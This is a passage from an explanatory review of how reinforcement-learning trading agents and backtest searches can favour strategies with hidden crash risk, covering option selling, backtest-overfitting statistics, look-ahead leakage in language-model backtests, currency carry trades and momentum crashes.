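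While a position stayed open, the reward was its change in value plus a bonus when option prices implied more volatility than the market had recently shown. The bonus gave the agent a direct incentive to keep the exposure when the premium looked high. The reward also subtracted a CVaR penalty and a small penalty for holding close to expiry. The researchers estimated the CVaR penalty mainly from the straddle's returns over the previous 260 half-hour observations, or 20 trading days, so it would be small after a quiet month.

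Between January 2024 and June 2026 the agents returned 37.5% on average, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.70 and a maximum drawdown of 4.0%. Holding every straddle to expiry returned 11.6%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 and a maximum drawdown of 12.8%. Most of the improvement came from the first stage of training, in which a network learned to imitate the exits that would have been best in hindsight. That network returned 35.6% on its own, while agents that learned only from the reward made almost nothing.

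In a separate five-run comparison, removing the CVaR penalty raised the average return from 35.6% to 36.8% and the maximum drawdown from 4.00% to 4.16%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but a developer relying on this test would have little reason to keep the penalty. The test period had short bursts of volatility in August 2024 and April 2025 but nothing like 2008 or March 2020. Wang and colleagues caution that the 4% drawdown is not an upper limit on the strategy's risk.

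In *SOTA*, Xie and Liu (2026) gave their agent much more choice. They trained a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to pick from nine families of option strategies on an S&P 500 fund and nine large US shares. The model learned first from a stronger model's trades and then by RL, with the change in the log of the portfolio's value as its reward. Over six months of testing, it returned 18.3%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.60 and a maximum drawdown of 9.0%.

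SOTA made money on 29% of its trades, and its average win was 4.7 times its average loss. Option sellers normally show the reverse, with frequent small wins and occasional large losses. Among the stronger model's trades, 31% of bought straddles were profitable, compared with 63% of iron condors, which sell options and buy cheaper ones further from the current price to cap the loss. SOTA's low win rate therefore suggests that it mostly bought options, though win rates alone can't prove this. After the imitation stage, the model had won 37.5% of its trades, with wins about as large as losses. The final version moved further from the typical pattern of option selling, but it also trained without news, so reinforcement learning may not be the whole reason.

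SOTA's set-up also left less room for hidden tail risk. The log reward heavily penalizes near-total losses, the iron condors and similar strategies limit the possible loss, and a stop-loss closes losing positions. But Xie and Liu used about three months of data and kept only the 144 of the stronger model's 1,000 runs that had a Sharpe ratio above 0.75. Over such a short period, a seller of insurance could easily pass that filter by luck.

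No published experiment yet seems to show that an agent rewarded for its Sharpe ratio, and free to buy or sell options, learns to sell volatility without being told to. The nearest work uses neural networks that learn directly from historical data, without RL. In *Deep Learning for Options Trading*, Tan, Roberts and Zohren (2024) trained networks for risk-adjusted returns and let them buy or sell straddles on large US shares from 2010 to 2023. The networks had much better risk-adjusted returns than existing trading rules.

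Even so, these data are poorly suited to testing for the effect. The average straddle returned +1.41% a month but the median return was −15.61%, so someone who sold all of them would have made money on most of them but lost money overall. A reward for winning months would favour selling in that market, but the Sharpe ratio would not favour selling every straddle. Options on the whole index would make a better test, because their sellers have historically earned a premium.

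In *Taming the Greeks*, a follow-up on Nasdaq 100 shares, Tan, Roberts and Zohren (2026) warn that training only for risk-adjusted returns can load a portfolio with unwanted risks. They added a penalty for exposure to the direction of share prices, which reduced that exposure and, with the right weight, also improved risk-adjusted returns. A network could have satisfied a simple version of the penalty by shrinking all its positions until it barely traded, so the researchers penalised exposure relative to the size of the positions. But a portfolio that is neutral to small price moves, such as a sold straddle, can still lose heavily from large ones, so a penalty on direction alone would not stop a network from selling volatility.

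A direct test could use a simulator with known crash odds. Researchers would train the same Sharpe-rewarded agent on data with crashes and on data without them, using fairly priced options in some runs and expensive ones in others, and record how much crash protection it sold in each case. If it sold fairly priced protection only when its data contained no crashes, the lack of crashes in the data would explain the behavior. If it still sold protection after training on many crashes, the cause would be either the reward or a premium large enough to justify the risk.

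## Does searching through many strategies select those that have not crashed yet?

Even without training an agent, a developer can end up with a crash-prone strategy by backtesting many trading rules and keeping the one with the highest score. This happens because a rule that amounts to selling crash insurance scores very well until the crash comes. Statisticians have good tools for discounting luck in such a search, but those tools use the returns in the sample, so they can't correct for a crash that the sample doesn't contain.

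### The best of 1,000 worthless rules

Backtest overfitting means choosing a rule because it fits accidents in past data that won't recur. It becomes more likely as a developer tries more rules. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, adds that analysts and academics rarely report how many rules they tried, so investors can't judge how much of a result is luck.

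Suppose a developer tests 1,000 independent rules on five years of data and none of them has any skill. Their true Sharpe ratios are all zero, but the measured yearly ratios scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The expected ratio of the best of N such rules is approximately

SR₀ = s × [(1 − c) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + c × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured ratios, c is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below with probability p. With 1,000 worthless rules, the term in brackets is about 3.25, so the highest measured Sharpe ratio is expected to be about 1.45. With ten such rules, the expected highest ratio is about 0.70.

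If 100 of the rules are replaced with independent copies of the example strategy, which has a 1% chance of crashing each month, about 55 copies get through the five years without a crash. Their yearly Sharpe ratios cluster around 3.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.55, so nearly all of them beat every unskilled rule. The winner will almost certainly be one of these copies, with a measured ratio a little under 5. But its true Sharpe ratio is zero, and it has a 45% chance of crashing within the next five years.

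The developer sorts the rules only by their measured ratios, with no preference for tail risk itself, and the example strategy ranks first whenever its record contains no crash. A single copy among the 1,000 rules would rank first about 55% of the time, and with six independent copies, the chance that one of them ranks first would be 99%. Longer records reduce the problem slowly. With 20 years of data, the best unskilled rule would have an expected ratio of only 0.73, but about nine of the 100 copies would still have no crash in their records.

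Real searches are less clear-cut. Many rules are variants of one idea, so luck raises the best result among 1,000 of them less than it would among 1,000 independent rules. Few real strategies have a Sharpe ratio of 3.5 even in good times. But Lo's simulated put-selling fund reached 1.94 over eight years, compared with an expected ratio of only about 1.15 for the best of 1,000 unskilled rules over the same period.

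### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define overfitting by what happens to the winner on other data. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the chance that the rule with the best score in one part of the data ranks below the median rule in the rest. They estimate it as follows:

1. Put the returns of all N rules in a table, with a column for each rule and a row for each period.
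2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks. Sixteen is a reasonable number in most cases.
3. List every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
4. For each choice, find the best rule on the chosen half and its rank on the other half. Divide the rank by N + 1 to get ω, which is near 1 for a rule that is still among the best.
5. Calculate ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative when the rule ranks below the median. The PBO is the share of choices for which the result is zero or less.

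One demonstration tested 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction on 1,000 days of random prices. The best rule had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was negative. But the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 55%. Adding a real monthly pattern to the prices raised the best rule's ratio to 1.54 and lowered the PBO to 13%.

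For the search with 100 copies of the example strategy, the PBO would be about 26%, well above the customary limit of 5%, so the test would flag the search. The winner on any half of the data is a copy that didn't crash there, and it has a 26% chance of crashing in the other 30 months. The test works here because the copies crash independently and many of them crash within the sample.

Real sellers of crash insurance tend to lose money together. If all 100 copies crashed in the same months, there would be a 55% chance that none of them crashed in five years. In that case, the copies would take the top places in both halves of every split, and the PBO would be close to zero. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure accounts for a break in market behaviour only if the break is in the dataset. They also warn against using the PBO to choose strategies, since optimising for it would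 itself cause overfitting.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for both the number of trials and returns that don't follow a bell curve. Their measure is

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + ¼(g₄ − 1) × SR²) ).

SR is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and Φ converts the result into a probability. SR₀ is the expected best ratio among unskilled rules, calculated with the formula above, with s taken from the spread of the ratios in the search. The DSR therefore compares the winner's ratio with SR₀ rather than with zero. Analysts usually want a DSR of at least 0.95.

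The remaining terms are the skewness g₃ and the kurtosis g₄. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when extreme returns are more common. If SR is positive, negative skewness and high kurtosis both enlarge the denominator, which lowers the DSR of any strategy whose SR exceeds SR₀.

This correction fails to detect the hidden tail risk in the winning copy of the example strategy. The winner's monthly ratio is about 1.4, and SR₀ for the whole search is about 0.86. Its 60 crash-free months have a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, so the DSR is about 0.998 and the strategy passes easily. With the true skewness of −9.7 and kurtosis of 96, the formula would give about 0.70 and the strategy would fail, but an analyst can't calculate those values from a record without a crash. If the record did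 include a crash, the measured Sharpe ratio would be negative and the strategy would fail even without the correction, so the correction never changes whether this strategy passes. It is more useful when moderate losses recur often enough to appear in the sample.

*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) describes a real search with a similar gap. It tested 901 versions of a pairs trade on PepsiCo and Coca-Cola shares, which bets that two prices that have moved apart will come back together. The best version had a DSR of 0.423, so luck could easily explain its result. A separate adjustment for skewness and kurtosis left its Sharpe ratio at 0.28, which suggests that unusual returns mattered little. But both calculations left out the Covid period, when such a strategy might have had its most unusual returns.

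A long calm record also makes the test easier to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applied the DSR after 545 trials with only 139 days of test data, which set the threshold at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 a year. A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3.5 would fail, but it would pass comfortably after five years without a crash, even though it would be no safer.

Other corrections have the same weakness. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, propose cutting a reported Sharpe ratio by an amount that depends on the number of tests. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compares ways to estimate the winner's true ratio and finds that the James–Stein method, which pulls each estimate toward the average of all the rules, does best in many realistic settings. For 1,000 unskilled rules, this method would pull the winner's 1.45 almost to zero, but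 in the search with 100 copies of the example strategy, it would reduce the winner's ratio only from about 4.9 to 3.8. Pav's simulations draw returns from a bell curve, so they don't test the method on strategies that crash.

### How well machine-found strategies hold up

Language models make it easy to search through many trading strategies. An agent can propose a strategy, backtest it and revise it dozens of times before its user sees a result. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) built a system that records every trial. The model could combine only approved features of past prices and volumes, and it had no access to the later data used for the final test.

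The table compares Sharpe ratios in the years available for designing strategies with those in later years. For the shares, the design years were 2017 to 2021 and the later years were 2022 to 2025. For the exchange-traded funds, the design years were 2007 to 2016 and the later years were 2017 to 2025.

| Strategy | Design years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Best share strategy found by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 0.18 |
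| Best share strategy found by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| Holding all the shares equally | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Best strategy a model found for 39 funds | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| A person's rule for the same funds, fixed in advance | 0.34 | −0.15 |
| Holding all 39 funds equally | 0.33 | 0.71 |

GPT-4.1's best strategy came from a search with 102 recorded trials. Its deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) was 0.86, too low to pass, so it had been correctly rejected before the later data came in. Its probability of backtest overfitting was only 0.01, because it kept its rank among candidates that mostly lost money. Five smaller searches with the same model all produced strategies from one family, which trades on bursts of volatility. All five made money in the later years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the DSR test. Failing the test doesn't prove they were worthless, because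 Gencay calculates that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of new data to stand out clearly from luck, even before any correction for the search.

RL portfolio agents have also had trouble beating simple rules. Aarnio (2025), in *AI-Driven Portfolio Management*, trained three kinds of agent on ten large US shares from 2010 to 2019 and tested them on 2020 to 2024. Splitting the money equally gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.075, while the agents had 0.916, 0.840 and 0.805. These differences could easily be due to chance.

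Training adds another hidden search, because an RL agent's result depends on the random seed, the number that sets its starting point and random choices. Djomo Goimba (2026), in *Seed Sensitivity and Risk Efficiency in PPO-Based Portfolio Allocation*, trained the same agent with five seeds on five large technology stocks. The agents' Sharpe ratios averaged 0.79, compared with 0.83 for an equal-weight portfolio, and their maximum drawdowns averaged 30.1%, compared with 26.5%. The best seed had a Sharpe ratio of 1.78 and the worst −0.16, so a developer who reported only the best would have overstated the average by 0.99. The agents also often put nearly everything into one stock, which a high Sharpe ratio from a lucky seed would not reveal.

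### Backtests that contain the future

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a backtest gives a strategy information that nobody had at the time. A wrong timestamp can cause it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that bought shares after good earnings headlines and sold them short after bad ones. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but this meant trading at closing prices on 178 headlines that came out after the close. When the backtest used publication times and traded at the next market opening, the rule lost 0.067% a trade.

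Language models add a leak that is harder to remove. Their training text includes later accounts of what markets did, so a model asked to predict a price move from 2022 may be drawing on those accounts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for this by asking a model whether a share rose or fell on a given day, without any other data. One of its examples is a headline about a loan to Kodak, whose shares rose by as much as 318% the next trading day. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, about share price moves over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for dates after its training data ended.

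Estimates of how much this memory inflates backtest results vary widely. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared two six-month periods, one in 2021 and one in 2024, in which the market's return was about the same. Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the 2024 period, and total returns were 50% to 72% lower. Because they compared only one pair of periods, some of the drop may have other causes.

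*DatedGPT* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison between models trained only on text from before the test dates and models also trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratios of portfolios based on the models' assessments of news from 3.37 to 3.52, from 3.20 to 3.65 and from 0.86 to 1.46. A fourth comparison showed no such gain. Memory also doesn't always produce excess returns, since none of Wang's 91 runs, many of them on years the models could remember, had a statistically significant return beyond what market and style exposure explained.

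The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) doesn't detect leakage. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design years, 51.5 in the later years and a DSR of 1.00.

Leakage could also hide tail risk when the backtest includes a crash. A model whose training data covers the March 2020 crash could sell options throughout 2019 and stop in February 2020, so its backtest would show the premiums without the losses. It would have no such information about the next crash. This is a conjecture, since these studies measure returns and recall, not whether models avoid crashes that were in their training data.

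The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends strict time splits and describes tests that hide company names and dates from the model. The cleanest way to avoid the leak is to test only on data from after the model's training ended, but that may leave just a few months. The example strategy has a 94% chance of getting through six months without a crash, so such a test can easily miss the tail risk.

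### Economic reasons and held-out data

Many researchers would reply that a careful developer starts from an economic reason why a strategy should make money, tests few versions and keeps some data aside for a final check. These precautions do limit the role of luck. Gencay points out that a single strategy specified in advance needs almost no deflation, because there was no search.

Economic reasoning gives less protection against tail risk, because buyers pay a premium for crash insurance, which is a sound economic reason to sell it. A developer who asks only why it should earn money would approve a strategy that sells crash insurance. It is more useful to ask which losses the buyers are paying to avoid, and whether the backtest includes any of them.

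Held-out data also work much better against luck than against hidden crash risk. If the developer tests the winner on another five years of data, a worthless rule that reached 1.45 by chance has less than one chance in 1,000 of doing so again. The winning copy of the example strategy has a 55% chance of getting through those five years without a crash, or 89% if the held-out data cover only one year. If the developer keeps trying candidates until one passes, the held-out data become part of the search. About 30 of the 100 copies would have no crash in either five-year period.

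Bailey and colleagues also object that developers often know how markets behaved in the held-out years, and that choosing different years can lead to different conclusions. They cite advice against holding out data when a sample has fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a weekly strategy.

A developer can make held-out data a better test by choosing a period with a known crash of a kind that hurts the strategy. Aarnio's test years included the Covid crash, and October 1987 or the autumn of 2008 would be a severe test for a put-selling strategy. However, a language model's training data probably includes accounts of all three crashes.

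## Why do currency carry trades earn steadily and then lose suddenly?

In a currency carry trade, a trader borrows in a currency with a low interest rate and lends in one with a high rate. The trader earns the difference between the two rates if the exchange rate stays the same, but loses money if the high-interest currency falls far enough. The trade involves no options, but its returns often resemble those from selling put options. A trading system could easily discover the trade because interest rates are public and change slowly.

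### Borrowing yen to lend Australian dollars

*Carry Trades and Currency Crashes* (Brunnermeier, Nagel and Pedersen, 2008) gives an example from 8 November 2007, when a trader could borrow yen for three months at a yearly rate of 0.87% and lend Australian dollars at 7.09%. Suppose the trader borrows ¥10 million and, to keep the numbers simple, an Australian dollar costs ¥100. The loan buys A$100,000, which grows to about A$101,770 in three months, while the debt grows to about ¥10,022,000. If the exchange rate hasn't moved, the trader makes about ¥156,000. If the Australian dollar has dropped to ¥90, the trader loses about ¥862,000, which is more than five quarters' worth of profit. A trader who put up ¥1 million of their own capital would gain 16% in the first case and lose 86% in the second.

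The trader breaks even if the Australian dollar falls to ¥98.47. According to the theory of uncovered interest parity, this is exactly the rate the market expects, so the trade should earn nothing on average:

E[S₁] = S₀ × (1 + r_low) / (1 + r_high)

S₀ and S₁ are the prices of the high-interest currency, in units of the other currency, at the start and end of the period covered by the two interest rates. If investors expected a profit from the trade, they would buy the high-interest currency until its price rose enough to remove that profit. "Uncovered" means that the trader hasn't fixed the future exchange rate in advance.

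In practice, high-interest currencies have not fallen enough to cancel their interest-rate advantage. *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) measures the returns to a carry trade spread equally over as many as 20 currencies against the US dollar. From February 1976 to July 2009, the trade earned 4.8% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, compared with 0.37 for US shares. Its skewness was −0.65, slightly milder than the −0.81 for shares. In the financial crisis, the trade lost 10.7% from its peak in July 2008 to its low in February 2009, while shares lost 51.6% from their peak in October 2007 to their low in February 2009.

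Other versions of the carry trade have done much worse. Jurek (2013), in *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades*, built a portfolio using only the ten major currencies known as the G10, with larger positions where interest rates were furthest from the middle. It earned 5.2% a year from 1990 to 2012 but lost about 35% in 2008. A system that simply favours the widest interest rate gaps would build a portfolio closer to Jurek's.

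### Why carry traders sell together

Brunnermeier and colleagues studied eight major currencies against the US dollar from 1986 to 2006. They found that the larger a currency's interest rate advantage over the dollar, the more negatively skewed its returns were, which they sum up as "Up by the stairs and down by the elevator". They argue that this happens because carry traders depend on borrowed money and all have to close their positions at once when funding becomes scarce.

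Suppose the broker of the trader with ¥1 million of capital and a ¥10 million position requires a deposit of 5% of the position. A 3% fall in the Australian dollar costs the trader about ¥300,000. The remaining ¥700,000 is well above the required ¥485,000, so the trader can keep the whole position. But if the broker reacts to the volatility by raising the requirement to 10%, ¥700,000 supports a position of only ¥7 million. The trader must then sell ¥2.7 million of Australian dollars, or 28% of the holding, and buy yen to repay part of the loan. Those trades push the Australian dollar down and the yen up, so other carry traders lose money and some have to sell too.

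A wider interest-rate gap attracts more traders, which would explain why it goes with more negative skewness. The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. Carry trades lose money when funding is tight and volatility rises, but bad economic news could cause both the losses and those conditions. Brunnermeier and colleagues also found that currencies with similar interest rates move together more than other factors would predict, as they would if traders holding the same currencies were forced to sell.

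### August 2024 and the yen in 2026

A large unwinding of this kind happened in early August 2024. Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024), in *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), traced it to news that seemed minor. The Bank of Japan had raised its interest rate, and US employment figures published on Friday 2 August were somewhat disappointing. The following Monday, Japan's TOPIX share index fell by 12% and the VIX briefly rose above 60. The yen gained more than any other currency, and the Mexican peso fell furthest among the high-interest currencies. Japan's securities clearing house raised by 60% to 80% the deposits it required for bets that share indices would rise, so traders who were already losing money had to put up more cash.

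The size of the trade is uncertain because much of it takes place through private contracts. Speculators' bets against the yen in futures markets had peaked at only about $14 billion. Aquilina and colleagues estimated hedge funds' currency forwards (private agreements to exchange currencies later at a fixed rate) at up to about $160 billion. Yen loans to non-bank borrowers outside Japan were about $250 billion, and a broader measure of yen lending to offshore centres exceeded $500 billion. They took $250 billion as a rough middle estimate of the trade's size, which is probably too low because of gaps in the data. According to BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024), hedge funds had become increasingly exposed to the markets at the centre of the turmoil, but its data stop before August, so they can't be used to identify who sold.

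The panic was short. By Friday 9 August the S&P 500 had recovered all of that week's losses, and the currency moves were not unusually large compared with earlier carry crashes. A backtest on monthly returns could therefore miss the days on which a broker would have closed a heavily leveraged trader's position. Traders also had some warning, since the yen had stopped falling in the first half of July and jumped on 24 July.

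In 2026 the yen rose sharply again, this time after Japan and the United States bought yen in their first joint intervention since 2011. AsiaOne's *US dollar weakens sharply against the Japanese yen after market interventions* (2026) reported that the dollar was trading above ¥163 in late July, a 40-year high. By 3 August the dollar had briefly fallen to ¥155.20, according to Xinhua's *Japanese yen rises sharply against U.S. dollar amid warnings of further intervention* (2026). Someone who had borrowed yen to hold dollars at the peak would have lost nearly 5% within days, before counting leverage.

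The loss doesn't seem to have driven carry traders out. A German market report, *Noch hat niemand den japanischen Yen-Carry-Trade aufgelöst* (2026), found that speculators added 28,900 futures contracts betting against the yen in the week to 1 September. Later that month, *Dollar reversal could scupper EM carry boom, dealers warn* (Lipsky, 2026) reported concern that a stronger dollar or a surprise rate rise could force traders to unwind carry trades in emerging-market currencies.

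### How much of the return pays for crashes?

If carry traders earn their return by bearing crash risk, a trader who buys insurance against crashes should give up most of that return. Burnside et al. and Jurek tested this by adding currency options to the trade, but they chose different options and reached different conclusions. The returns in the table are yearly averages.

| | Burnside and colleagues | Jurek |
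|---|---|---|
| Period | February 1987 to April 2009 | January 1999 to June 2012 |
| Currencies | Six, each against the US dollar | Ten, in any of 45 pairs |
| Option strikes | Close to the current exchange rate | About 1.4 monthly standard deviations away |
| Return without options | 2.96% | 5.58% |
| Return with options | 1.58% | 5.27% |
| Skewness without options | −0.71 | About −1.1 |
| Skewness with options | +0.72 | About −0.4 |

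Burnside and colleagues argue that the carry return reflects a peso problem, meaning that traders are paid for a rare event that isn't in the sample. They used the options to work out what that event would have to be like. Let p be its monthly probability, m′ the value of the stochastic discount factor when it happens, and z′ the unhedged trade's return in that month. The most the hedged trade can lose is h. Neither trade costs anything to set up, so the average of m times the return must be zero for both:

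(1 − p) × A + p × m′ × z′ = 0

(1 − p) × Aₕ + p × m′ × h = 0

Here A and Aₕ are the averages of m times the return in ordinary months, without and with the hedge. Combining the equations gives

z′ = h × A / Aₕ,

so the size of the loss doesn't depend on p or m′. In the data h averaged −1.05%, A was 0.29% and Aₕ was 0.14%, which implies a loss of only about 2.2% in the month of the event. A second set of option prices gave 3.9% to 4.4%.

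Such small losses can justify the return only if they come when money is extremely valuable. If the event happens once in 700 months, m′ has to be about 93 times its ordinary average. Burnside and colleagues concede that their method can always find values that fit the carry trade, so they repeated the calculation for US shares. They got a factor of 68 and a loss of 19%. The two factors are compatible, but their standard errors are so large (48 and 55) that this is a weak test. The calculation also assumes that no such event happened in the sample, which includes the autumn of 2008, and it doesn't identify what would count as one.

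Jurek objects that options with strikes near the current rate insure against ordinary losses as well as crashes, so their cost overstates the payment for crash risk. Hedging each currency against the dollar can also mean paying to insure dollar risk that the portfolio doesn't have. With cheaper options that paid out only after larger moves, crash insurance accounted for about 4% to 6% of the return. The share was 8% to 10% when the portfolio had no net exposure to the dollar, and 20% to 30% after a cautious allowance for trading costs. The published version, *Crash-neutral currency carry trades* (Jurek, 2014), puts the share at no more than one-third and rejects the peso explanation.

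However, Jurek's hedged portfolio still lost nearly 35% in 2008. Each month it bought new options with roughly the same chance of paying out, so their strikes were set further from the current exchange rate as markets became more volatile. The losses also came in a run of bad months instead of one collapse, and the trader bore part of each month's loss before the insurance applied. Jurek therefore shows that insurance against sudden jumps was cheap compared with the carry return, but not that an investor could have avoided a large loss by buying it.

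It is also unclear what the rest of the return compensates investors for. Jurek found that carry returns moved with those of a strategy that sells puts on the S&P 500, and that no statistically significant return remained after adjusting for this exposure. This suggests that much of the carry return is compensation for losing money when shares do badly, even if not for currency crashes in particular. But Daniel, Hodrick and Lu (2014) conclude in *The Carry Trade* that exposure to falling share prices cannot explain the profits. They trace the unexplained return to the trade's exposure to the dollar, and that part of the return has little skewness.

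The answer also depends on the sample and on how researchers build the hedge. In an earlier draft of *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades*, Jurek used data from 1990 to 2008 and found that returns were indistinguishable from zero after hedging crash risk and removing dollar exposure. Jurek's later design better isolates the premium for sudden crash risk, so the claim that this risk explains most of the return looks doubtful. But the 2008 loss is enough reason to treat carry trades as exposed to tail risk.

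### What a learning system would see

The interest gap is an unusually good input for a trading agent because it is available before the trade, barely changes from day to day, and accounted for essentially all of the average return over Jurek's full sample. The losses come from the exchange rate, which is much harder to predict. An agent rewarded for profit or a high Sharpe ratio would probably learn to hold high-interest currencies if its training data were mostly calm. Burnside and colleagues estimate one event in 700 months. At that rate, a 268-month record has a 68% chance of containing none.

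Adjusting for risk could make the agent's timing worse. A common rule sizes a position in proportion to its expected return divided by its variance. If the interest gap stays the same and yearly volatility falls from 10% to 7%, the position roughly doubles. Aquilina and colleagues report that a related measure, the interest gap divided by the volatility priced into currency options, peaked for the yen carry trade in the first quarter of 2024. An agent following that measure would have found the trade most attractive a few months before the crash.

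This is an inference from how carry behaves, and experiments that test it are hard to find. The currency agent that Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca trained with a quadratic reward counted the interest earned and paid on its positions, so it could have learned to collect carry. Its information ratio of 0.52 over seven years doesn't show whether it did, because following price trends could produce the same figure. A useful test would report the agent's exposure to interest-rate gaps alongside the skewness of its returns and its largest drawdown.

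An agent trained on data that include 2008 might learn to cut its positions when volatility rises. That rule could have helped in 2008, when losses built up over months, but the agent would have had much less time to act in August 2024. If many agents learned the same rule, their selling would add to the spiral.

Giving the agent option prices as a warning signal may not help much either. Jurek found that currency returns tended to become more negatively skewed after carry trades had done well, while option prices implied the opposite. Crash insurance was therefore relatively cheap when the risk had risen, and an agent that relied on the price of that insurance would have been least cautious after a long run of gains.

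## Why do momentum and other crowded strategies crash?

Carry traders tend to lose money when markets fall and funding becomes scarce, while momentum traders lose most when share prices rebound after a long fall. Momentum traders buy the shares that have risen most over the past year and short those that have done worst, which means borrowing and selling shares that they must later buy back. Average profits have been large, but the crashes have been worse than those of the share market itself. A trading system could easily find this strategy because the strategy needs only past prices.

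### Crashes in a rising market

In *Momentum Crashes*, Daniel and Moskowitz (2015) studied US shares from January 1927 to March 2013. Each month they ranked shares by their return over the previous year, leaving out the latest month because prices often reverse over such short periods. They bought the top tenth and sold short an equal value of the bottom tenth. This strategy earned 17.9% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the market. Its skewness was −4.70, compared with −0.57 for the market.

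The two worst months for momentum were July and August 1932, when the strategy lost 61% and then 74%. The market had fallen by about 90% since 1929, but it gained 82% in those two months. The past winners rose by 32% and the past losers by 232%. Something similar happened from March to May 2009, when the market rose by 26%, the winners by 8% and the losers by 163%. Both times, the winners that the strategy owned made money, but the losers it had sold short rose far more.

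The market rose in all 15 of momentum's worst months, and in 14 of those cases the market had fallen over the previous two years. A test on falling markets can therefore miss the danger. During the financial crisis, momentum did well while the market was still falling, so a developer who tested it only on the autumn of 2008 would have had no warning of its losses the following spring.

Momentum can go decades without a severe crash. None of its 15 worst months fell between February 1974 and December 2000, and its Sharpe ratio from 1975 to 1999 was 1.18. A developer could have trained an agent on those 25 years without including any of the 15 months. Seven of them came in the next 13 years, when the Sharpe ratio was 0.22.

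### Why past losers behave like call options

After a long market fall, the worst-performing shares often belong to companies with heavy debts. In March 2009 the losers were down 84% from their peaks on average, and they included Citigroup, Ford and General Motors. A theory that Robert Merton published in 1974 treats such a share as a call option on the company's assets. Shareholders receive whatever is left after the debts, but never less than zero:

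share value when the debt is due = max(assets − debt, 0)

Suppose a company owes $90, due now, and has assets worth $92, so its shares are worth $2 in total. If the assets gain 10%, the shares are worth $11.20. If the assets lose 10%, the shareholders lose only their $2. Someone who has sold these shares short can therefore gain $2 or lose $9.20 from equal-sized moves in the assets.

The same lopsidedness appears in the strategy as a whole. Daniel and Moskowitz defined a bear market as one with a negative return over the previous two years. In bear markets, momentum's beta, its sensitivity to the market's return, was −0.70 in months when the market fell and −1.51 in months when it rose. Leaving aside the strategy's average profit, momentum gained about 7% on average when the market fell 10%, and lost about 15% when it rose 10%. Selling call options on the market produces a similar pattern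 of returns. The worst months were much worse than these averages. In April 2009, the market rose 10.2% and momentum lost 45.5%.

Outside bear markets, the strategy's beta was only about −0.03, so an investor who measured it in good years would have no reason to expect the market exposure that the strategy takes on after a long fall in the market.

Company debt can't be the whole explanation, because Daniel and Moskowitz found signs of the same pattern in currencies, commodities and government bonds, though with weaker statistical support. They leave the underlying cause open.

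Momentum crashes are also hard to hedge. An earlier study by Grundy and Martin seemed to show that removing momentum's market exposure would have avoided the losses of the 1930s, but it estimated that exposure partly from later returns, which is another case of look-ahead leakage. When Daniel and Moskowitz used only past returns, the hedged strategy did no better than the unhedged one over the full period and did worse in the 1930s.

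### What volatility scaling can prevent

A simpler remedy is to hold less of the strategy when its recent returns have been volatile. In CFA Institute's *Timing the Market* (2018), Pedro Barroso reported that momentum's yearly volatility ranged from 3% to 128%, and that more than half of this variation was predictable. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was about 1.7 after calm months and 0.28 after risky ones.

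Barroso and Santa-Clara (2015), in *Momentum has its moments*, used this to set the size of the position:

w = target volatility / volatility over the past six months

A fund that targets 12% annual volatility takes its full position when recent volatility is 12% and half of it when volatility is 24%. *Risk-Managed Momentum Outperforms* (Swedroe, 2015) summarises the results for 1927 to 2011. Scaling the position this way raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.53 to 0.97 and moved the skewness from −2.5 to −0.4. The scaled position ranged from 0.13 to 2.00 times the unscaled one, and was smallest in the early 1930s, in 2000 to 2002 and in 2008 to 2009.

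Barroso and Santa-Clara conclude that scaling "virtually eliminates crashes", which seems too strong. According to the research site CXO Advisory, which summarised an earlier draft of the paper, scaling cut the worst monthly loss from 80.0% to 28.4% and the largest drawdown from 97.0% to 45.2%. These are large improvements, but an investor who has lost 45.2% still needs a gain of about 82% to recover.

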